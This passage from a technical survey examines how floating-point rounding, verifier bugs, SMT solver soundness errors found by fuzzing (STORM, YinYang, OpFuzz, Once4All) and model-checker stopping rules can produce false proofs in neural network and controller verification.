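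In single precision, Murray found false proofs only at radii far smaller than anyone uses. In half precision, the same search found them at radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009. The largest is within a factor of about sixteen of 0.141, the smallest standard radius. Engineers often use lower precision to save time and memory, which makes a certificate that ignores rounding less trustworthy.

### Fixing the environment

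Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, but they expect that one will need strong assumptions about the deployment environment. Under their Proposition 6.1, outward rounding works for a deterministic environment if its number format and the order of additions in every sum are known and the verifier uses the same ones.

A deterministic environment is fairly easy to get on a CPU, judging by the 64 platforms that repeated their results. On GPUs, TensorFlow has a setting that makes it use the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest. But different GPUs support different algorithms, so results can still differ between GPU models. Cordeiro and colleagues add that PyTorch and Keras let users control which algorithm is chosen, but ONNX Runtime does not.

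An engineer who uses this approach has to freeze the processor model, the number of cores, the library versions and the batch size, and repeat the verification if any of them changes. This may be realistic for a flight computer that runs the same program for years, but it is much harder on a cloud service where the provider chooses the hardware.

### Using whole numbers

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so a sum comes out the same in any order, provided the total doesn't exceed the largest number the format can hold. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to achieve practical soundness, and Schlögl and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reportedly removed all differences between platforms.

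Switching to another floating-point format is less effective. In tests by Schlögl and colleagues, one model produced nine different results across a set of CPU platforms in single precision, four in double precision and three in half precision.

Converting a network to fixed-point arithmetic changes its weights, so a proof about the original network no longer applies. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifying the converted network also needs different methods, such as bit-vector formulas or integer optimisation, because mainstream verifiers work with real numbers.

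### Showing that every sum is exact

An engineer can keep floating-point arithmetic if no sum in the network ever needs rounding. Jia and Rinard proposed restricting weights and values to multiples of a fixed step, with a similar aim. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that anyone can check for a finished network, and applies it to small networks whose weights a language model wrote from a plain-language specification, without training.

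Suppose that a neuron's inputs, weights and bias are all binary fractions, so that every term in its sum is a whole multiple of some unit. By Theorem 1, single precision computes the sum exactly in any order if the unit is within the format's range and the absolute values of the terms add up to at most 2^24 units. Every partial sum is then a whole number of units no larger than 2^24 in magnitude, which single precision can represent. If every layer meets these conditions, the running network equals f on the stated inputs, so the theoretical and deployed problems are the same.

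For example, if the inputs are multiples of 1/2 and the weights are multiples of 1/4, each product is a multiple of 1/8. With 100 inputs no larger than 10 and weights no larger than 3, the absolute values of the products add up to at most 3,000, or 24,000 units of 1/8, far below the limit of about 16.8 million. The single-precision version of the sum with 512 ones, where ω is 2^24, fails the condition because ω and −ω alone contribute 2^25 units.

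Eleven of the 15 networks in the main test met the condition, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that each of the eleven is exact on a stated set of inputs. One verifies the checksum of 16-digit card numbers and is correct on all 10^16 of them. Another finds shortest paths and is exact up to a distance of 4,096, but gives wrong answers beyond that. In half precision, it is wrong from the first step.

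Networks trained in the usual way will rarely qualify, because their weights typically use all 24 binary digits of single precision. A weight and an input just below 1 can each be a multiple of 2^−24, which makes their product a multiple of 2^−48. Measured in units of 2^−48, that single term can be nearly 2^48, about 17 million times the limit.

For such weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues apply the standard error bound layer by layer and check that the network's margin exceeds the accumulated error. This worked for a network that reads Roman numerals, where the total error is at most 0.0088 and the margin is 0.5. The bound was looser for a network that computes income tax. When PyTorch runs that network, its answers are within $0.18 of the correct tax for every whole-dollar income, but the bound that covers every order of evaluation is $1.90. They did not certify any transformers.

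Theorem 1 holds for any order of addition, but not for every method of calculation. It does not hold if the hardware silently switches to a shorter number format, as some GPUs do to save time. Nor does it hold for Winograd and Fourier convolution, which transform the numbers before multiplying them. GPUs in the experiments by Schlögl and colleagues automatically selected both convolution methods, so an engineer who relies on the theorem still has to control which algorithms the software may use.

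## Software verifiers applied to neural network code

Engineers who run small networks on microcontrollers can convert them to C and verify the program instead of the network file. The C program largely fixes the order in which a machine adds the terms of a sum, which an ONNX file leaves open. General software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC try to prove that no input makes an assertion in the program fail. They model the rounding in every operation, so their proofs apply to the function that runs rather than to its real-number counterpart.

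Even a single line of code can behave differently in real and floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function defined as x / (|x| + 1). On real numbers, its output always rises with x. In single precision, SoftSign(15) is exactly 0.9375, but three representable numbers higher, at about 15.0000029, the output falls to 0.93749994. It falls because the exact denominator lies halfway between two representable numbers and the machine rounds it up.

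### From a C neuron to a formula about bits

The following program contains one neuron, which applies a ReLU to the earlier sum x + 2^24 − 2^24:

```c
float x = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
__VERIFIER_assume(x >= 0.0f && x <= 1.0f);
float y = fmaxf((x + 16777216.0f) - 16777216.0f, 0.0f);
assert(y <= 0.5f);
```

The first line lets x be any single-precision value, and the second restricts it to [0, 1]. The verifier gives each intermediate result its own name and negates the assertion, which produces these conditions:

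- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- s = round(x + 2^24)
- t = round(s − 2^24)
- y = max(t, 0)
- y > 0.5

Any values that satisfy all five form a counterexample.

The verifier then replaces each number with 32 true-or-false variables: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. It describes addition as a circuit that shifts the digits of the smaller number to the right until the exponents match, adds the digits column by column, and rounds. In each column, the carry is 1 if at least two of the three incoming bits are 1. If two of those bits are called a and b, one of the clauses expressing this rule is "not a, or not b, or carry". A solver can search for values that make all the clauses true, but a bug in the solver could make the verdict wrong.

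In this example, the shift moves the digits of x past the last digit that fits, so s is 2^24 for every permitted x. This makes t and y 0, so the last condition fails and the solver returns "unsat". As before, that answer is correct for the program but not for the function on real numbers.

Loops in network code usually run a fixed number of times, so the verifier can cover the whole program by writing out every pass. But the resulting formula grows quickly. Multiplying two 24-digit binary numbers involves 576 products of single bits, and a layer that connects 64 neurons to 64 others needs 4,096 such multiplications. Known weights simplify many of these multiplications, but the formula remains large.

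### 912 programs with known answers

NeuroCodeBench 2.0, released in October 2025, tests how well software verifiers handle neural network code. It has 912 C programs, ranging from single calls to the exponential function to networks with about 170,000 parameters. The property to be checked is known to hold in 450 of them and fail in 462.

The designers checked every permitted input for 211 programs. This is feasible for a function of one number because single precision has only about 4.3 billion values. These checks cover the mathematical functions, the activation functions and a set of small networks trained to imitate a polynomial. For each of those networks, the designers found the largest error in a small interval, then wrote three properties with an error limit below that value, which fail, and three with a limit above it, which hold.

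The expected verdicts for 370 programs follow mostly from how the programs were built. These programs include the SAT ReLU logic puzzles, single layers with simple properties, networks whose output can't change faster than their input, and 80 properties of Hopfield networks, which repair corrupted patterns of signs. The designers ran each Hopfield network on its lowest and highest permitted inputs and used the results as bounds on the outputs for all inputs in between. This assumes that a larger input never produces a smaller output. Half of these networks use SoftSign, which violates this assumption in single precision, so rounding could make some of the expected verdicts wrong.

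The remaining 331 programs are translations of VNN-COMP benchmarks from 2022. The designers re-ran the known counterexamples on the C code and dropped two instances whose counterexamples no longer worked, which left 206 confirmed violations. For the other 125, they had to rely on neural network verifiers' proofs, which assume real-number arithmetic. This weakness did not affect the error count, because no software verifier contradicted any of the 125 labels.

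### Results for eight tools

The designers tested eight verifiers in the versions and settings their developers submitted to the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers. Each run had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory.

| Tool | Correct proofs | Correct violations | False proofs | False alarms | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
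| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC gave 371 correct answers, ESBMC 162 and Pinaka 115. Of all 7,296 runs, 1,018 gave an answer, and 225 of those answers (22%) were wrong. The published summary lists 11% of verdicts as correct and 3% as incorrect, but these percentages are shares of all runs, including the 86% that ended without an answer.

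Most of the errors were false alarms, which made up 215 of the 753 reported violations. Only ten of the 265 reported proofs were false. All ten came from PeSCo on SAT ReLU and account for 29% of that tool's proofs.

ESBMC solved the most programs of any tool without an error. But everyone who wrote the paper also works on ESBMC. They say they treated it as an outside tool and made no changes to it for the study. A bigger reason for caution is that 607 of the 912 programs come from the first version of the benchmark, which developers had already used to correct their tools before the 2024 competition.

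Almost all the wrong answers came within the first few seconds, while the correct ones were spread more evenly over the 900 seconds. Almost a third of the inconclusive results also came within seconds, often because a tool stopped at a function it didn't support.

### Missing mathematics

Many of the false alarms come from the C mathematics library, math.h. A program that calls tanhf, the single-precision hyperbolic tangent, normally contains only the function's name. The code is in a separate library, so the verifier has to supply its own model of the function. CBMC often lets a math function return any number, or any number in a plausible range, such as −1 to 1 for the cosine.

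This model can't produce a false proof as long as it includes every value the real function can return. But it makes many true properties look false. For example, the exponential of x is at least x + 1 for every real x. If the model allows the exponential of 0 to be −5, the verifier reports a violation that no real run could produce. A verdict reached this way is still correct if the property happens to fail for another reason, which may explain some of CBMC's 305 correct violations.

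Other tools handled mathematical functions more carefully. 2LS has a list of these functions and rejects programs that call them. UAutomizer reports that it could not complete the proof when its log lists its rough model of tanhf as the cause.

The designers tried to fix the problem by adding the C source of these functions to each program, first from the MUSL library and then from CORE-MATH. MUSL cut CBMC's false alarms from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in the number of correct answers. But CPAchecker went from no errors to 17 false alarms, and PeSCo's false proofs rose from 10 to 27. Three tools returned "unknown" on every program. Over all eight tools, errors fell from 225 to 95, but correct answers also fell, from 793 to 716.

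Some of the errors are unrelated to math.h. CBMC raised 24 false alarms on SAT ReLU, which uses only basic arithmetic. When the designers ran the networks on the inputs CBMC supplied, the outputs didn't violate the property. The designers did not look for the causes inside the tools, and PeSCo's false proofs also remain unexplained.

### After the errors came out

The first version of the benchmark appeared in 2023 and became part of SV-COMP in time for the 2024 edition. Developers could see the programs in advance, and several told the designers informally that they had fixed a large share of the wrong results before the competition.

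ESBMC's history shows how much such a test can reveal. The designers ran the competition versions from 2018 to 2026 on the newer benchmark:

| Edition | Correct proofs | Correct violations | False proofs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 119 | 92 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 350 | 71 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 345 | 91 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 134 | 97 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 59 | 55 | 0 | 0 |

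The jump in 2022 came from a faulty implementation of k-induction, which proves a property of a loop by showing that it holds for the first k passes and that whenever it holds for k passes in a row, it also holds for the next. Although 40% of the faulty version's proofs were false, it almost tripled the number of correct ones, so counting only solved problems would have made it look like a great improvement. The bug went unnoticed until the benchmark's first release. Fixing the errors also removed most of ESBMC's correct proofs, many of which the same fault had presumably produced by luck.

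The tools' developers found mistakes in the benchmark too. In two programs about a lunar lander, a missing exponent in the input limits left no permitted inputs. The property therefore held trivially in both, although one was labelled as violated. Two other programs had a reversed inequality. The benchmark's designers found a wrong label on a Hopfield network whose output approaches 1 but doesn't always reach it.

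Version 2.0 joined the competition in 2026 and had a smaller effect. The network code is part of the floating-point category, which has 1,400 tasks. An ESBMC entry scored 1,009 out of a possible 2,371 points in that category (SV-COMP, 2026). CBMC and Pinaka, which were entered without active support from their developers, scored −785 and −351 respectively.

### Checking verdicts with other verifiers

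SV-COMP normally asks a verifier for a witness, a file that other programs, called validators, use to try to confirm the verdict. A violation witness describes a run that reaches the error. A correctness witness typically lists invariants, which are statements that hold whenever the program reaches a given line.

NeuroCodeBench did not use this validation process, because the validators are specialised software verifiers and could be wrong about the same code. CPAchecker and UAutomizer both serve as validators in the competition, but on NeuroCodeBench CPAchecker answered only 37 of 912 questions, and a quarter of UAutomizer's answers were wrong. If a verifier and a validator both allow tanhf to return any number, the validator may confirm the verifier's false alarm.

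Beyer and Strejček (2026) report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that SV-COMP does not support correctness witnesses for floating-point programs. A proof about such a program earns points if it agrees with the expected answer stored with the task. This still gives SV-COMP an advantage over VNN-COMP, which penalizes a false proof only if a rival tool finds a counterexample. In SV-COMP, a correct proof earns 2 points and a false one loses 32, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 94% chance of being correct.

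Validators also make mistakes on other kinds of program. In one large group of violation witnesses, Beyer and Strejček count 131 correct witnesses that CPAchecker rejected and 158 that UAutomizer rejected. These counts are uncertain because, for many witnesses, a vote among the validators decides whether the witness is correct. The vote requires at least two answers and 75% agreement.

The designers could check a reported violation by running the program on the supplied input, as VNN-COMP does. They did this for suspicious reports from CBMC and ESBMC, but Pinaka supplied no inputs.

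### What exact arithmetic buys

Software verifiers model rounding exactly, but they rarely finish on a whole network. On average, the tools correctly solved 42% of the single-layer programs, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. ESBMC solved 16 of the 96 SAT ReLU programs, none with more than eight logical variables. In the 2026 VNN-COMP, CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable instances of the competition's version of SAT ReLU, which has up to 100 variables, although its proofs are about real numbers. On the 296 programs from reinforcement learning, which include controllers for docking a spacecraft and flying in formation, CBMC gave 80 correct answers and the other seven tools gave none.

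A proof about C code also depends on how the compiler and processor treat that code. The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of basic arithmetic and of the functions in math.h to each implementation, and it allows a compiler to keep intermediate results in a wider format than the program asks for. If a compiler used double precision this way in the one-neuron example, an input of 1 would give exactly 2^24 + 1, y would be 1, and the assertion would fail despite the proof. Some compilers also merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. The newer C23 standard is meant to bring math.h into line with the usual floating-point rules, but the engineer still has to check which library and compiler settings the finished device uses. The proof also doesn't cover the same network running in PyTorch on a graphics processor.

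Exhaustive testing avoids most of these assumptions for a function of one single-precision number. An engineer can run the compiled code on the device itself with all 4.3 billion inputs, which tests the compiler, the library and the processor together. Two independent inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations, which is too many to test exhaustively.

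## Fuzzing campaigns against SMT solvers

A software verifier such as ESBMC can translate a program correctly and still report a false proof, because the SMT solver it relies on may wrongly return "unsat". Since 2019, several groups have looked for such errors by fuzzing solvers with millions of artificial formulas. Most of this work targets the widely used solvers Z3 and CVC4, or CVC4's successor, cvc5.

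Papers in this field call any wrong "sat" or "unsat" a soundness bug, so their bug counts include both false alarms and false proofs. Here, "wrong verdict" means either one.

### How a solver reaches a verdict

Suppose a user asks whether two numbers x and y, both at least 0, can satisfy

(x > 3 or y > 3) and x + y < 2.

The solver's Boolean search treats each comparison as a true-or-false variable and ignores its arithmetic meaning. To satisfy the "or", it first sets x > 3 to true and passes its choices to the arithmetic part of the solver, which finds that x > 3, y ≥ 0 and x + y < 2 can't all hold. The search records that combination as forbidden and tries y > 3, which leads to the same kind of conflict. No options remain, so the answer is "unsat".

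Solvers also simplify the formula before the search starts. Rewriting rules replace an expression with an equivalent one that is easier to handle, such as x + 0 with x, and preprocessing steps change the formula as a whole, for instance by eliminating a variable. Each rule has to be right for every possible argument. Replacing x/x with 1, for example, can fail when x is 0. Other rules fail on empty strings, or when an operator has three arguments and the programmer assumed two. After such an error, the search may correctly solve a different problem from the one the user posed.

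Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, examined 478 code changes that fixed bugs their fuzzer OpFuzz had found. They identified the code for rewriting formulas and for non-linear arithmetic as weak components of both Z3 and CVC4. Most fixes changed fewer than 100 lines, and the fixes of ten lines or fewer mostly dealt with corner cases that the developers had missed.

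### A false "unsat" from Z3's rewriter

One of OpFuzz's formulas uses XNOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits are equal and 0 if they differ. With three arguments, XNOR(a, b, c) means XNOR(XNOR(a, b), c). The formula states that these two expressions are equal for some 8-bit values a, b and c. They are equal for all values, so the right answer is "sat", but Z3 returned "unsat". The paper calls the formula unsatisfiable, which is evidently a slip.

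The fault was in the rewriter for bit vectors, which computed XNOR as the negation of XOR. This is correct for two arguments but not for three. If all three bits are 1:

- The correct calculation gives XNOR(1, 1) = 1, and then XNOR(1, 1) = 1.
- Z3's rule gives XOR(1, 1, 1) = 1, and then negates it to 0.

The two results also differ for the other seven combinations of bits, because Z3's rule negates once instead of twice. The rewritten formula therefore required a bit vector to equal its own negation, which the search correctly found impossible. Z3's main developer fixed the bug with a 17-line change that made the rewriter handle the arguments two at a time.

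### STORM: satisfiable by construction

A fuzzer can easily produce random formulas, but not their correct answers. FuzzSMT, from 2009, therefore mainly found crashes, which can be detected without knowing the correct answer. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by changing an existing test in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer.

Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*, present STORM, which builds only satisfiable formulas. It starts from an existing formula, called a seed, and works in three phases:

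1. It chooses a value for every variable and records which parts of the seed are true under those values. Suppose the seed contains two statements, A and B, and the chosen values make A true and B false.
2. It combines the recorded parts at random with "and" and "not", and works out whether each result is true. For example, "(not A) and B" is false.
3. It picks some of these parts and combinations for the new formula, and negates the false ones. The result here is: A, and not B, and not ((not A) and B).

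The values from the first phase satisfy the whole formula, so an "unsat" answer is a false proof. Z3 gave that answer when it used an optional simplification step called dom-simplify. The logically equivalent formula "A and not B" did not trigger the bug. Mansur and colleagues had obtained the formula that did by simplifying a 194-line formula from STORM.

The campaign tested seven solvers and found 29 bugs of this kind in three of them. Developers had fixed 19 by the time of the paper. Z3 and its experimental or optional components had 23, Yices2 had four and MathSAT5 had two. Five of Z3's bugs were in a new arithmetic solver that its developers had asked to have tested. The campaign found none in CVC4 or the other three solvers. None of the seeds triggered a new bug without mutation. The paper doesn't report how long the campaign lasted.

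STORM can't expose a wrong "sat" because it never builds an unsatisfiable formula. It also keeps the seed's basic comparisons and only combines them differently. To see how many bugs it misses, Mansur and colleagues collected 21 false-"unsat" bugs that other people had reported over three months and developers had fixed. STORM reproduced six of them, although longer runs might have found more.

### YinYang: fusing two formulas

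Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, merge two formulas that have the same known answer. Take these two, which have no variables in common:

- x > 0 and x > 1, which x = 2 satisfies
- y < 0 and y < 1, which y = −1 satisfies

Their tool, YinYang, adds a variable z that stands for x + y. This means that x equals z − y, and y equals z − x. The tool replaces some occurrences of x and y with these expressions and joins the formulas:

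x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1.

The old values, together with z = 1, satisfy the new formula, so the right answer is still "sat". But the solver now has to reason about three connected variables instead of two separate ones.

Merging two unsatisfiable formulas takes more care, because replacing a variable can make the result satisfiable. For example, "x > 0 and x < 0" has no solution, but replacing the second x with z − y gives "x > 0 and z − y < 0", which x = 1, y = 2 and z = 1 satisfy. YinYang therefore adds the condition z = x + y, which forces z − y to equal x. It joins the two formulas with "or", so the solver has to refute both.

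In four months of 2019, YinYang generated about 800 million tests for Z3 and CVC4. Winterer and Zhang's team reported 57 bugs, of which developers confirmed 45 and fixed 41. The confirmed bugs include 12 crashes and 29 wrong verdicts, 24 in Z3 and five in CVC4. Eight of Z3's wrong verdicts also occurred in a version released three years earlier. The method seems to depend on the variable replacement, since joining the seeds without it reproduced only five of 50 bugs.

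Z3 and CVC4 both returned "sat" on one unsatisfiable formula about strings. CVC4's developers had missed a case in which the solver converts an empty string to a number. Comparing the two solvers would not have revealed the errors, because their results agreed. Winterer and colleagues detected them because they already had a known answer for the formula. That answer was not fully independent of the solvers, since they had used Z3 to label the seed formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable and CVC4 to check the labels. If both solvers had made the same mistake on a seed, the error would have carried over into the tests.

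### OpFuzz: changing one operator at a time

OpFuzz is much simpler, at 212 lines of Python. It swaps an operator in a seed for another that accepts the same types of argument and returns the same type of result. It can replace ">" with "=", because both compare numbers and return true or false, but not with "×", which returns a number. Two such changes produced another false proof in Z3:

1. The seed was 2a/a > a·a > 1.
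2. Changing both comparisons, which belong to a single operator, gave 2a/a = a·a = 1.
3. Changing a multiplication to a division gave 2a/a = a/a = 1.

The last formula implies 2 = 1 for any a other than 0. SMT-LIB, the standard language for these formulas, lets a solver give 0/0 any value, as long as it always uses the same one. The formula therefore holds when a = 0 and 0/0 = 1, so Z3's answer of "unsat" was wrong. An engineer whose formulas never divide by zero would not run into this particular case.

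OpFuzz swaps operators in formulas, which can change the correct answer unpredictably, so it relies on differential testing between Z3 and CVC4. Between September 2019 and September 2020, Winterer and colleagues used it to report 1,092 bugs. Developers confirmed 819 and fixed 685. The confirmed bugs include 501 crashes and 184 wrong verdicts (157 in Z3 and 27 in CVC4). In another 102, the solver correctly answered "sat" but gave values that didn't satisfy the formula.

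### Later campaigns and language models

*Fuzzing SMT Solvers via Two-Dimensional Input* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports 518 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4 after six months of testing. Developers fixed 469 of them. By September 2022, the website of the Yin-Yang project, which covers OpFuzz and later tools, listed 386 wrong verdicts in Z3, of which 256 had been fixed, and 77 in CVC4 and cvc5, of which 68 had been fixed.

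Language models can write test formulas directly, but about half of those formulas are invalid, and calling a model for every test is slow. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) uses a model only during setup. For each type of data a solver supports, GPT-4 reads the documentation, summarises the grammar and writes a Python program to generate valid expressions. The fuzzer tries 20 expressions from each program and sends any error messages back to GPT-4, for up to ten rounds. After setup, the fuzzer takes formulas that triggered bugs in the past, removes some of their parts and fills the gaps with new expressions.

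The fuzzer can cover new features quickly. Eleven of the bugs it found involve recently added or solver-specific features that, according to Sun and colleagues, earlier fuzzers could not have reached. But if only one solver supports a feature, the fuzzer has to compare different versions of that solver, so it can't detect an error that all of them contain.

Once4All ran about ten million tests on development versions of Z3 and cvc5. It found three wrong verdicts in Z3 and one in cvc5, so solvers still gave false answers in 2025. Most of the bugs it found affected only the development versions, which suggests that developers keep introducing new ones. One developer replied to a report, "This was a new bug that I introduced in my last patch". But three of the Z3 bugs were more than six years old, and all the earlier campaigns had missed them.

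| Fuzzer | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed | Wrong verdicts | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 29 | 29 | 19 | 29, all false "unsat" | not counted |
| YinYang | 57 | 45 | 41 | 29 | 12 |
| OpFuzz | 1,092 | 819 | 685 | 184 | 501 |
| Once4All | 45 | 43 | 40 | 4 | 35 |

The drop in wrong verdicts from 184 to 4 may partly reflect better solvers, but the campaigns also differed in their methods, seeds and settings, so the table can't show how much each factor contributed.

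### Few errors in competition

SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, gives a very different impression. In the August 2025 results, cvc5 has an error score of 0 in each of four tables. It solved 3,772 of 6,313 problems in *UFNIA (Single Query Track)* (2025), 1,714 of 4,426 in *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), 952 of 1,040 in *BV (Single Query Track)* (2025), and 223 of 300 in the linear integer arithmetic results of SMT-COMP (2025). Yices2 solved all 3,821 problems in *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025), also without an error.

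cvc5 therefore gave 6,661 answers in these four tables with no recorded mistake. If the problems were a random sample of what users ask, its error rate would very probably be below one in 2,000. But they are mostly public benchmarks, which developers can run before the competition and whose errors they can fix. STORM's seeds included the 2019 competition's problems, and the 29 bugs appeared only after it had rearranged them.

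Even a small rearrangement of a problem can make a solver answer wrongly. SMT-COMP's organisers use a scrambler, a program that disguises each problem without changing its meaning, so that solvers can't recognise it. When they used a different scrambler in 2006, Barcelogic 1.0, a winner in 2005, gave five wrong answers on 102 problems. Its answers were correct without the scrambler, so the organisers had accidentally run a metamorphic test.

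The 2026 SMT-COMP rules include a model-validation track for checking the values that a solver returns with a "sat" answer. Checking an "unsat" answer requires a proof certificate instead.

### Why bug counts are not error rates

Bug counts measure how many separate faults people have found, not how often users get wrong answers, since one fault can affect thousands of queries or none. Of Once4All's ten million tests, 727 triggered a bug, or about one in 14,000, and developers traced these to a few dozen faults, most of which caused crashes. This rate can't be used to estimate how often bugs occur in normal use, because the tests started from formulas that had exposed bugs before.

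Many of the faults are also in code that a given user never runs. Of the 819 confirmed bugs from OpFuzz, 330 appeared only when the testers changed the solver's default options. The type of data matters too. Winterer and colleagues break down the 184 wrong verdicts by the type of formula:

- 61 were in formulas about strings, which neural network verification doesn't use.
- 36 were in non-linear arithmetic on real numbers, which many controller proofs need.
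- 9 were in linear arithmetic on real numbers, which is enough for a ReLU network.
- 1 was in floating-point arithmetic.

These figures don't show that floating-point reasoning is safer than string reasoning, because OpFuzz tested each type in proportion to its number of seeds.

STORM failed to reproduce 15 of 21 known bugs, which suggests that the true number of faults could be far higher than the counts. A low average error rate also would not protect a user whose formulas all contain a construction that the solver handles incorrectly. For example, a verifier that produced a three-argument XNOR for every program would have triggered Z3's bug every time.

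### Solvers behind neural networks and controllers

Few of today's fast neural network verifiers depend on Z3 or cvc5. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, handles ReLUs itself, and most of the leading tools in VNN-COMP use bound propagation, sometimes with a MILP solver. The bug counts above therefore don't apply to these tools.

General SMT solvers matter more for neural control certificates, such as the Lyapunov function that Hu and colleagues trained to show that a controller brings a system to rest. Checking such a certificate usually requires non-linear arithmetic, which was one of the weak solver components in the OpFuzz study.

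In some methods, the solver searches for a violation, training corrects the network there, and the loop repeats until the solver returns "unsat". Fossil, which trains networks as Lyapunov functions this way, can use Z3 or dReal as its solver. False proofs are more likely to matter in such a loop, because it stops at the first one. Suppose a solver wrongly returns "unsat" for one in 1,000 faulty candidates, independently each time. If the loop would otherwise go through 200 faulty candidates before it reached a good one, the chance that it accepts a faulty one is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

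### What "delta-sat" means

dReal handles non-linear formulas over real numbers, including those with sines and exponentials. No algorithm can decide all such formulas exactly, so dReal solves an easier problem. The user chooses a small positive number δ (delta), and dReal gives one of two answers:

- "Unsat" means that the original formula has no solution.
- "Delta-sat" means that a relaxed formula, in which every condition may fail by up to δ, has a solution. The original formula may or may not have one.

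If the original formula has no solution but the relaxed one does, both "unsat" and "delta-sat" are correct answers. A delta-sat answer can therefore be a false alarm without a bug in the solver, much like a counterexample that a MILP solver accepts within its tolerance. The relaxation doesn't cause false proofs, although a bug in the solver's code could.

For example, suppose a system's state x changes at the rate −x, so it moves towards 0. The function V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function because it changes at the rate −2x², which is negative everywhere except at 0. To prove this for x between 0.01 and 1, an engineer uses dReal to search that range for a state where −2x² ≥ 0, but no such state exists.

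With δ = 0.001, however, the relaxed condition is −2x² ≥ −0.001, which holds for every x up to about 0.022. dReal can then return delta-sat with a state near 0.01, even though V is falling there at a rate of 0.0002. The engineer can reject this supposed violation by calculating the rate at that point, but that doesn't prove the property for the rest of the range. Reducing δ to 0.0001 allows dReal to prove it. The relaxed condition then holds only for x up to about 0.007, which is below the range even after dReal relaxes the lower end by δ, so dReal has to return unsat.

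No choice of δ works if the range includes 0, where V doesn't fall at all. Excluding only the point 0 doesn't help, because V's rate of change gets arbitrarily close to 0 around it, so the relaxed formula still has a solution there. An engineer using dReal for such a proof has to leave out a small region around the resting point, as Hu and colleagues did with their solver, and prove stability there by other means.

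## Wrong probabilities from probabilistic model checkers

The δ that a user sets in dReal limits how far the solver may relax the formula. Probabilistic model checkers also have a precision setting, often one millionth, but for many years it did not limit the error in the result. A tool could report a crash probability of one in ten million for a system that crashes half the time.

### From a learned policy to a Markov chain

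A Markov decision process (MDP) becomes a Markov chain once a policy π fixes the action π(s) in each state s. Each state then has only one set of next-state probabilities, and a Markov chain consists of just the states and these probabilities.

Suppose a robot in a corridor has two actions. "Fast" takes it to the exit with probability 0.9 and makes it crash with probability 0.1. "Slow" takes it to the exit with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves it where it is. A network that always picks "slow" gives a chain without crashes. If the network picks "fast" 20% of the time at random, the two sets of probabilities mix:

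- exit: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58
- crash: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- stay: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

The probability x of an eventual crash satisfies x = 0.02 + 0.4x, so x is 1/30. A larger chain has one such equation per state. States where the event has happened get the value 1, and states from which it can't happen get 0.

To build the chain for a trained network, a program runs the network on the initial state, keeps only the chosen action, and adds the states that this action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The chain describes the network as it ran during construction. If the deployed network rounds differently and picks another action in some state, its chain has different probabilities there.

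### Value iteration and its stopping rule

Solving the equations directly is often too slow for large models, so most tools use value iteration. It sets every unknown value to 0 and repeatedly recomputes each state's value from those of its possible successors. After k rounds, a state's value is the probability of reaching the target within k steps. For an MDP, each round also takes the maximum or minimum over the actions. In exact arithmetic, the values rise towards the true probabilities and never exceed them.

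The tool has to decide when to stop. Take a system that, in each step, crashes with probability 10^−7, shuts down safely with probability 10^−7, and otherwise keeps running. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the true crash probability is 0.5. After k rounds, value iteration has reached

x_k = ½ · (1 − (1 − 2·10^−7)^k).

One common rule stops when no value changes by more than 10^−6 in a round. Here the first round raises the value from 0 to 10^−7, so the tool stops and returns 10^−7. Another rule, which compares the change with the value itself, stops after about 912,000 rounds, at a value near 0.083. Both rules measure how much the values change in a round, and that change can be small while the values are still far from the answer.

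Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping early understates the probability of a crash. Crash probabilities of 0.5 and 0.083 would both violate a requirement of at most one in a million, but the first rule leads to a false proof that the requirement is met. If the target is a success, the same error is cautious because it understates the probability of success.

Simulation would reveal the mistake only if the runs were long enough. An average run of this system lasts five million steps. If a tester cut each run off after 10,000 steps, about 99.8% of them would stop before reaching a crash or a shutdown.

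*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports wrong probabilities from two widely used tools, PRISM and Storm. On a small MDP in which the best policy reaches the target with probability 0.75, both tools returned 0.7248 with the precision set to 10^−6, an error about 25,000 times the requested precision. With 10^−8, they returned 0.7497. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule for value iteration until about a decade ago.

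### Bounds from both sides

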